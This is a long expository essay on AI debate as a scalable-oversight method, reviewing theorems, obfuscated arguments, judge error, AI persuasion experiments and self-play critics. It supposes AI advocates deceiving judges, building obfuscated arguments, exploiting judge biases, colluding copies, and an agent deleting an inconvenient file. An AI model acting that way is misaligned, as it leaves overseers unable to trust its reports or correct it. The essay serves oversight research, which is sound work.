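*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more exactly. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript together, to decide every case correctly.

Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with 1,048,576 logical operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn the location, then three more for the operation's two inputs and Alice's result. The judge can decide the debate from those 23 bits. In general, for a calculation with s operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

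Their main theorem extends this to everything that an efficient debate can decide. For a question of length n, the judge needs to read at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, so doubling the length adds only a constant amount of reading. The problems that debate can decide with this little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length. In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's own reasoning, so that Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge can't read much less, because an answer that depends on every bit of the question requires reading at least log₂ n bits.

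No trial court decides a case on a few bits of the record, but the theorem's count covers only what the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful advocates, so Bob can always find the faulty operation, and their model leaves out the work of finding it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with human debaters showed how much depends on Bob's ability to find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions before human judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to deal with ambiguous statements, they added a rule they named cross-examination, which lets an advocate question a saved copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answers accordingly. The name comes from the courtroom, but no court can question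 a saved copy of a witness.

A dishonest debater could still win with an obfuscated argument, a long, wrong argument whose flaw neither side can easily find, even when both know there is one. To make such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer if accepted. After many rounds, some of the accepted claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

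Factoring is a simple example. RSA-2048 is more than 600 digits long, and a fast test shows that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has no smaller factors, and splits this into the claims that none lies below some number X and that none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false. To keep picking a false claim as the ranges shrink, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. In the earlier example, if Bob had been unable to add up the payments and had guessed at every halving, he would have reached payment 700 in only one debate out of 1,024.

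The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because many honest ones are long too. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can only say that it must contain a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same of a sound argument. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

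They did not think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest side could explain that checking its own proof is much easier than factoring. Their physics examples were harder to tell from honest arguments. They were also less sure that obfuscation adds much in free-form debates, where a liar has many other tactics. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

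### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

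Suppose Alice splits the false claim about RSA-2048 into ten subclaims, each covering a different range. Exactly one range contains a factor, and neither advocate knows which. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one, which is consistent with rejecting Alice's overall claim. Nine times out of ten, Alice will pick a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim into ten, Bob's next estimates need be off by at most one point, and Alice can't gain much from errors that small.

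If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins. A burden of proof has a similar effect in court, where a claimant who doesn't prove the case loses, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived their rule from the game's incentives.

The rule also makes it harder for Alice to defend some true claims. Bob could reject a sound proof with 100 essential steps by assigning each step a 1% chance of error, because the proof could fail if any one step were wrong. To guarantee that an honest Alice can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer must change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number that is smaller for more robust arguments.

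One example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, a single wrong step breaks the proof, so ρ is 100.

An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim wins against any Bob. If the argument is not stable, the protocol may reject true claims, but a suitable Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice's rewards low on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

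The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only if each claim has few subclaims. The theorem's bound on his computation grows by a factor of about 65,000 when the number of subclaims rises from five to ten. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the procedure that constructs him would need to know the true answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training produces such an opponent.

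The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

### An optimal protocol for stable arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

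In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could have reversed the result, and Bob would have had to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob reject an argument that fragile. For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob solves a standard optimisation problem to work out how often to pick each subclaim.

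In an argument with several levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at every level. With three levels and ρ equal to 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 300 independent debates would catch it at least 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Because debate checks a random sample of these instead, it looks more like an audit than a trial.

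The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each individual question and honesty is each advocate's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it can only ask for human judgements. For an argument with d levels, the number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ, which is the rate their own protocol achieves. They call the protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each question, not just the hardest ones. A better protocol would need to use some knowledge of how human judgement works, and they doubt that anyone could read human judgement like computer code.

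### What the proofs assume about the judge

All these protocols reduce a hard question to an easy one and rely on the judge to answer it. The protocol of Li and colleagues defines the judge's answer to a final question as correct. If people are consistently wrong about that kind of question, the theorem still holds, but the "right" answer it guarantees is based on their mistake.

In the payments example, suppose that payment 700 was a refund, which the accounts show as a figure in brackets, and that the judge always mistakes refunds for payments. Alice counts the refund as a payment and claims too high a total. Bob finds the error and names the correct half all ten times, which leads the judge to the refund. The judge misreads it as a payment and rules for Alice. Repeating the debate will produce the same verdict.

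Random sampling has the same weakness. If the 17 papers that Alice misrepresents all contain a statistical flaw that the judge can't recognise, Bob will pick them as often as before, but the judge will accept them every time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper left open whether debate can work with a judge who answers some questions wrongly. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial solution. It assumes the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One advocate, Bob, may replace the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, and the other, Alice, has to win anyway. If both advocates have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

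Irving points out that this fraction is hard to measure. People may be wrong about one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained advocates can steer debates towards unusual questions, and people might be wrong about most of those. Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many of the questions have no known answers. Someone suggested in reply that teams of experts could spend much longer on some of them.

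A lawyer may learn one judge's weaknesses over a career, but has little control over which questions decide a case. An AI advocate can learn where a judge goes wrong from a very large number of training verdicts, which is how judge hacking arises, and can then build arguments that lead to the questions the judge gets wrong. Human judges do make systematic mistakes, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such mistakes in oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimising AI-generated research concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

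Courts have appeals, panels of judges and rules of evidence partly because judges and juries make mistakes. The theorems about AI debate have no equivalent, because most of them assume that the judge's last answer is right. Defenders of the mathematical view can explain without legal precedent how a debate narrows a dispute, but they need some other protection against mistakes in that last answer.

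### Whether real questions decompose

The protocols also require that real questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano doubt that many important questions do. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An engineer's judgement, for example, may rest on years of seeing similar designs fail.

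Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that the relevant questions fall into two groups. A mathematical claim depends on every step of its proof, but software can check the proof if it is formal. Scientific claims usually rest on many imperfect pieces of evidence, so they may be stable enough for debate.

But counting pieces of evidence can mislead. Sixty-six papers that all rely on the same faulty survey are closer to one piece of evidence than to 66. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

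Researchers could test stability directly by having models break well-established conclusions from finished research projects into subclaims, then measuring how many subclaims would have to fail to reverse each conclusion. The results would show whether the number of debates needed is practical. With three levels, catching a false claim takes on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4, but 125,000 if ρ is 50. Planting errors in the underlying data would show whether subclaims that look independent fail together.

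A second set of experiments could repeat Barnes and Christiano's work with dishonest advocates who know how to make obfuscated arguments. Debate would pass only if the honest side won almost every time, because a format that beats consultancy on average could still fail against an advocate that had learned in training to obfuscate.

Because a low error rate on ordinary questions would not be enough, researchers would also need to test the judge on the final questions that trained advocates choose and compare its answers with those of experts who have much more time.

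## Advocates more persuasive and faster than any lawyer

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters. Supporters of AI debate expect an equally persuasive opponent to cancel this advantage, but sceptics think the judge would face two expert cases with no way to assess either.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a judge gives each side points, and the true side earns 3 more because the evidence favours it. Persuasive skill adds points to both sides. If the advocates are evenly matched, these points cancel on average, but in any one debate the judge may happen to prefer one side's examples or phrasing. If this luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true side wins 93% of debates. If more persuasive advocates raise the standard deviation to 12 points, it wins only 60%.

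The true side can also lose its 3 points. If the arguments become so technical that the judge can't tell which side the evidence supports, the judge is right only by chance, half the time. So even when the advocates are evenly matched, the judge has to recognise good evidence, and that evidence has to count for more than everything else that sways the verdict.

### How much lawyers' skill matters in court

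Lawyers differ in ability only within the human range, yet the choice of lawyer affects who goes to prison. The effect is hard to measure because good lawyers may attract stronger cases, so researchers have studied courts that assign lawyers roughly at random.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where public defenders represented every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders lowered the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62% in cases from 1994 to 2005.

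Skill in argument doesn't fully explain these differences. The public defenders put two lawyers on every case, with investigators as needed, and could hire expert witnesses without asking a judge for the money. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that appointed lawyers had less opportunity and incentive to prepare. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, found a similar pattern among co-defendants in San Francisco, where public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

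*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) came closer to measuring individual skill by comparing 76 lawyers in a single Las Vegas public defender's office that assigned its felony cases at random. Defendants whose lawyer ranked at the 90th percentile of ability had an incarceration rate 14 percentage points lower than those whose lawyer ranked at the 10th. Lawyers with ten years in the office obtained terms 17% shorter on average than lawyers in their first year.

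*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found that in minor criminal cases in Texas, moving from a 10th- to a 90th-percentile lawyer raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers in the study had less experience, so years in practice are not a reliable sign of skill. Some of the paper's results came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity. That fits the points model, in which skill matters most when the evidence gives neither side a large lead.

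Much of the better lawyers' advantage may have come from negotiating with prosecutors, since most criminal cases end without a trial. The studies also varied the skill of the defence while the prosecution's stayed the same on average. (Jennifer Bennett Shinall's *Slipping Away from Justice* (2010), which Anderson and Heaton cite, found that the prosecutor's skill mattered more.) The studies show that a better lawyer on one side can change the result, but not what happens when both sides improve together, as the advocates in AI debate would.

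### How courts ration argument

Courts limit how much a lawyer can present. US federal appeals courts cap each side's main brief at 13,000 words and often give each side about 15 minutes to speak. At trial, Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets judges exclude needlessly repetitive evidence.

Word limits on briefs work partly because lawyers are slow. A lawyer might draft a brief five or six times and try it out on a few colleagues. An AI advocate could write 10,000 versions and submit the one that a model predicted the judge would find most convincing. A 13,000-word limit would reduce how much the judge has to read without restricting the AI's search for the most persuasive version.

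### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. All four were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

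Some of the human persuaders were random members of the public. Others were selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

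| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. The 4.1-point lead in the last row compares them with the AI models in the same experiment. By the same comparison, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

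The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### What happened when the AI slowed down

Elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

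Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. They think most of the effect is explained by the number of factual claims, which the restrictions cut from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too.

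Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In each of these conversations, a single persuader argued for one side of a policy question, with no opposing advocate. The questions had no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants weren't trying to reach a correct verdict, and nobody pointed out false claims to them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may be more or less persuasive face to face, for instance in a courtroom, but they didn't test this.

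The experiments still give reasons to worry about debate. An opponent has to do the fact-checking that readers don't do, and 37 claims are a lot to answer. A false claim may take one sentence to make and a paragraph to refute. In the formal protocols, the opponent can point to a single error and the judge can ignore nearly everything else, but a free-form debate has no rule that makes the judge do this. A word limit would leave fewer claims to check, but both advocates could still choose the most persuasive ones.

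Some things that limit AI persuasion elsewhere would not protect a judge. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them, but a judge has agreed to give it. Persuasive effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In debate training, however, the algorithm uses the verdict as soon as the judge gives it, before the effect can fade.

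### Early debate experiments with more skilled advocates

Michael and colleagues provided the first evidence that an advocate's persuasive skill can help the judge when the advocate faces an opponent. The advocates were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

| Advocates | Correct verdicts in debate | Correct verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| People | 84% | 74% |

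Replacing GPT-4 with stronger human advocates raised the judge's accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 points in consultancy. The drop in consultancy came from dishonest consultants. People defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Supporters of debate predict this pattern.

The trend rests on only two levels of skill, though, and neither 6-point change was large enough to rule out chance. The human debaters were also better at finding evidence, quoting nearly three times as much new material from the story in each round as GPT-4 did. In the points model, their skill may have helped mainly by increasing the true side's lead on evidence. An advocate better only at phrasing might not have the same effect.

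The judges were also unusually well prepared. They came from the same group of 19 people as the debaters, most of whom had experience of competitive debating, and they could question the advocates after each round. Even so, they were overconfident, and were right 88% of the time when they reported being at least 95% sure. In 38% of the debates they judged incorrectly, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

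*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested the trend with language models as advocates, again using stories that the judge couldn't read. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% without advocates to 76% with debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. The researchers then made the advocates more persuasive without using the correct answers, for example by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing, and the judges still became more accurate.

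That result is harder for sceptics to explain, because the researchers selected for persuasiveness and this favoured the truth. But choosing the best of several drafts puts much less pressure on an advocate than training it on a very large number of verdicts. In both experiments, the honest side could also quote a story that its opponent could not alter, an advantage it may lack elsewhere. Michael and colleagues warn that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters did not find.

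### Judges who begin with a false belief

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion before they heard the arguments, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examined judges who did. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). About half the judges started with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one.

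Each judge first chose which of two statements was true. In the debate condition, the judge then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy took three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The study divided its 507 participants among five experiments, so the main result comes from roughly a fifth of them. The debate group also began below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. Its final score of 57.6% was well below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments. Part of the difference may be because the advocates had no shared text to quote, the turns were short, and the judges couldn't question the advocates.

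Judges were right more often when they were confident. People who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right in 61.3% of their verdicts. When they were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of all verdicts were that confident. Developers could therefore get more accurate rewards by discarding uncertain verdicts. But this would also reward advocates for making the judge feel certain, and training might weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

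Debate's effect on the accuracy of AI judges varied by model. When the researchers gave the judges no initial beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (just short of statistical significance), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers.

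The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. Among these judges, debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, it tended to strengthen whatever belief the judge began with. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one. An instructed belief may differ from one a person actually holds, so these results are better evidence of how models follow instructions than of how stubborn judges behave in general.

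All the advocates were following prompts, and none had been trained with rewards for winning. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can learn something from a debate between systems that know more than they do, but it doesn't show whether they would still learn from advocates that had practised on thousands of people like them.

### Rhetorical tricks in a contest with a known answer

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone can change a verdict when the evidence is almost the same. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story.

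The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks:

- Anchoring repeats early information so that it shapes how the judge sees everything after it.
- Jargon makes a claim sound expert without adding any substance.
- Fallacies include attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case, or treating one event as the cause of another because it came first.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer, in this case by adding another supporting reason.

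Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the trick and sometimes the other side did, so the researchers could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant.

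This preregistered study shows that style can sway judges even when the advocate has an opponent. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers selected debates in which the tricks seemed to work. They tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away.

The opponents also had no chance to respond, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. A real opponent could have told the judge that a technical term meant nothing or that a conclusion didn't follow. There is some reason to think this would help, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Fewer than a third of participants identified the right side even when asked, so most needed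 the help.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, with the true side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may be because the stories where it spoke first were easier to solve. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by running debates with the two answers in both positions. In a court, one side has to speak first, but software can show the same debate to different judges in different orders.

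Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and each side's replies. Legal scholars have also proposed this for courts. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. More careful people may simply be more likely to focus on physical evidence, so researchers would have to test whether a checklist makes other judges more accurate.

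### A wider gap between advocates and judge

Two advocates may cancel each other's persuasive skill and still leave a judge who can't follow either of them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

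1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared each model's general rating in a public ranking of chatbots with separate ratings they worked out for how well it performed each role in four games, including debate. In the debate game, two models argued for three rounds and a third judged. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters had no more success against the judge than weaker ones.

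The flat line for debaters supports the idea that opposing advocates cancel each other out, but the rising line for judges means that a weak judge is still a problem. Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 general points behind. They let oversight proceed in stages, so that each successfully overseen model could oversee a stronger one.

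| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time, so an estimate of 51.7% means that the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. This is true even though debate looks much safer than the other games.

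The estimate extends straight lines fitted to a limited set of models, which were following prompts and had not been trained to win. The pattern was similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth, neither judges' nor debaters' performance changed much with general ability. A person doesn't have a chatbot rating, so the graph can't show how far a human judge is behind a given model.

The experiment used the same questions for every model, so the flat line doesn't show that a human judge would stay as accurate when stronger advocates argue about harder questions. Developers build more capable systems partly to answer such questions, and a question can be too hard for the judge even if neither advocate has become any better at misleading people.

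### Experiments that could settle the dispute

None of the experiments described above trained advocates to persuade human judges and then checked the verdicts against known answers. Kenton and colleagues trained advocates but used a frozen model as the judge. A decisive experiment would need trained advocates, human judges, and questions on which the advocates' advantage over the judges could grow.

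Researchers could create questions with known answers by planting faults in otherwise sound research reports, like the fabricated earnings figures in the job-training example. They would train a model to debate such reports before human judges, saving a copy at regular intervals. Each saved copy would then debate itself on new reports in front of people who had never seen a debate. If opposing advocates cancel each other's persuasive skill, these people should judge at least as accurately with the last copy as with the first. If the sceptics are right, accuracy should fall towards 50% as training goes on.

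The same copies should also act as consultants. If accuracy fell in debate but fell much faster in consultancy, the opponent would still be helping, but not enough. The researchers would need many more verdicts than most studies so far have collected. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, telling 84% accuracy from 74% takes about 260 verdicts per condition. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies.

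Some of the debates should vary the length of the arguments, from about 50 to 300 words per turn, because Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of AI's persuasive power comes from volume. If short turns kept judges accurate as the advocates improved, it would be worth limiting arguments the way courts limit briefs. Other debates should let one advocate use the tricks that Liu and colleagues tested and let the opponent expose them. The researchers could also give some judges ten minutes, which is generous for a training verdict, and others several days, which is realistic for a release decision.

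To find out whether difficulty alone defeats the judge, researchers would need to make the planted faults more technical while keeping the advocates the same. Arithmetic errors would be the easiest level, and subtle errors in the statistical method would be among the hardest. If the judge's accuracy fell with difficulty but not with the advocates' training, that would suggest better-qualified judges as the remedy.

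The judges should report their confidence throughout. Falling accuracy would do less harm if judges realised they were confused, because developers could discard the uncertain verdicts. But if judges became more confident as they became less accurate, developers could not tell which rewards were teaching the model to mislead.

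## One model arguing both sides

Professional rules bar a US lawyer from arguing for both parties in a lawsuit, even if both agree to it. In AI debate, self-play has one model argue both sides, with a separate copy for each. Whether this weakens debate depends on what the legal rule protects and on how well one copy can find faults in the other's argument.

### Why a lawyer may not represent both parties

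The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that US states adapt. Under *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if representing one client means acting directly against another, or if other duties or interests could seriously limit the lawyer's work for a client. Clients can consent in writing to many such conflicts, but not when one is making a claim against the other in the same case.

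The North Carolina State Bar, whose rule is almost identical, explains in its commentary why one lawyer can't represent both sides. A client is likely to feel betrayed if their own lawyer acts for an opponent, and the opponent may fear that the lawyer will hold back. The clients' consent isn't enough, because courts also need someone to develop each side's case vigorously. The D.C. Bar adds that the ban preserves confidence in the adversary process. The D.C. Bar also applies the ban to whole law firms, so two partners can't take opposite sides either.

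One person may still be able to argue both sides well. The North Carolina commentary ordinarily lets a lawyer argue for one reading of a law in one court and against it in another, on behalf of different clients. The problem arises when a lawyer owes full effort and loyalty to two people on opposite sides of the same dispute.

AI advocates have no clients whose interests they could betray. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, each copy of the model also reasoned privately before writing its argument, so neither copy had more access to the other's reasoning than a lawyer has to opposing counsel's notes.

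A model that argues both sides needs rewards that make it argue each side vigorously. A lawyer who collected a success fee from whichever side won would earn the same either way. The model's total reward would likewise be the same whichever side won, because the two sides' rewards always add up to 1. Training therefore credits each turn only with its own side's reward, so the model learns to defend the answer when prompted as Alice and to attack it when prompted as Bob.

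Kenton and colleagues prompted Bob in two ways, either to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same under both prompts. Sharing a model with Alice did not make him lenient toward her. If anything, he became too zealous and quibbled over the wording of the problems.

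### Equal advocates at low cost

Michael and colleagues see using one model on both sides as an advantage, because it removes the inequalities of skill and resources that critics of adversarial litigation complain about and makes long proceedings affordable.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment estimated that generating about 52,500 answers, critiques and rebuttals on a single question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost around $500, or roughly one cent each. If a person judges a long debate, their time now costs more than generating the arguments.

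Equal skill doesn't guarantee an equal contest, because Alice and Bob have different jobs. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words made the debates even again but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

### Lies and shared mistakes

Suppose the report on the job-training scheme states that participants' earnings rose by 20% in the year after they joined. The figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the scheme raised their earnings. People often join just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, so many would have earned more a year later anyway.

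If Alice knows this and still credits the scheme with the 20%, Bob knows it too and earns a reward for telling the judge. Michael and colleagues point out that this works only if training explores widely enough for the model to discover how to refute its own lies.

A copy shares what the model learned in training but not its memory of a particular job. If the agent deleted an inconvenient file while writing the report, Bob has to find that out from the records, like any other critic.

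If the model never learned what is wrong with before-and-after comparisons, Alice defends the 20% sincerely and Bob misses the flaw. He still wants to win, so he attacks something else. A critic from another company, with different training, might have noticed the flaw.

Copies of one model might also share an interest in misleading the judge, in which case neither would expose the other.

Suppose a copy of the model catches 90% of lies but only 20% of honest mistakes, while an independently trained critic catches 60% of lies and 50% of honest mistakes. The mistakes the copy catches are mostly careless slips that the model wouldn't repeat on a second attempt. The critic catches fewer lies because it doesn't always know what the author knew.

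| 100 false claims (illustrative) | Caught by a copy | Caught by an independent critic |
|---|---|---|
| 80 lies, 20 mistakes | 76 | 58 |
| 50 lies, 50 mistakes | 55 | 55 |
| 20 lies, 80 mistakes | 34 | 52 |

Developers rarely know the mix in advance, which is a reason to use both critics. In the middle row, the two together would catch 78 false claims if their successes were unrelated. They would catch 70 even if, for each type of falsehood, the weaker critic found nothing the stronger one missed.

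There is little evidence on how often a copy exposes lies. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed the instruction. With more training, she ignored it and solved the problems correctly. But the same thing happened without Bob, so the test doesn't show that a copy is good at exposing lies.

### What a copy's critique did for the judge

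The evidence on mistakes is better. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, and in each one the critic was a copy of the model that had proposed the answer.

The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right answers and wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most of the answers are right. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts where the judge had reached the correct verdict, and show how often it worked through the problem itself. In the open models' names, a figure such as 122B is the size in billions of parameters.

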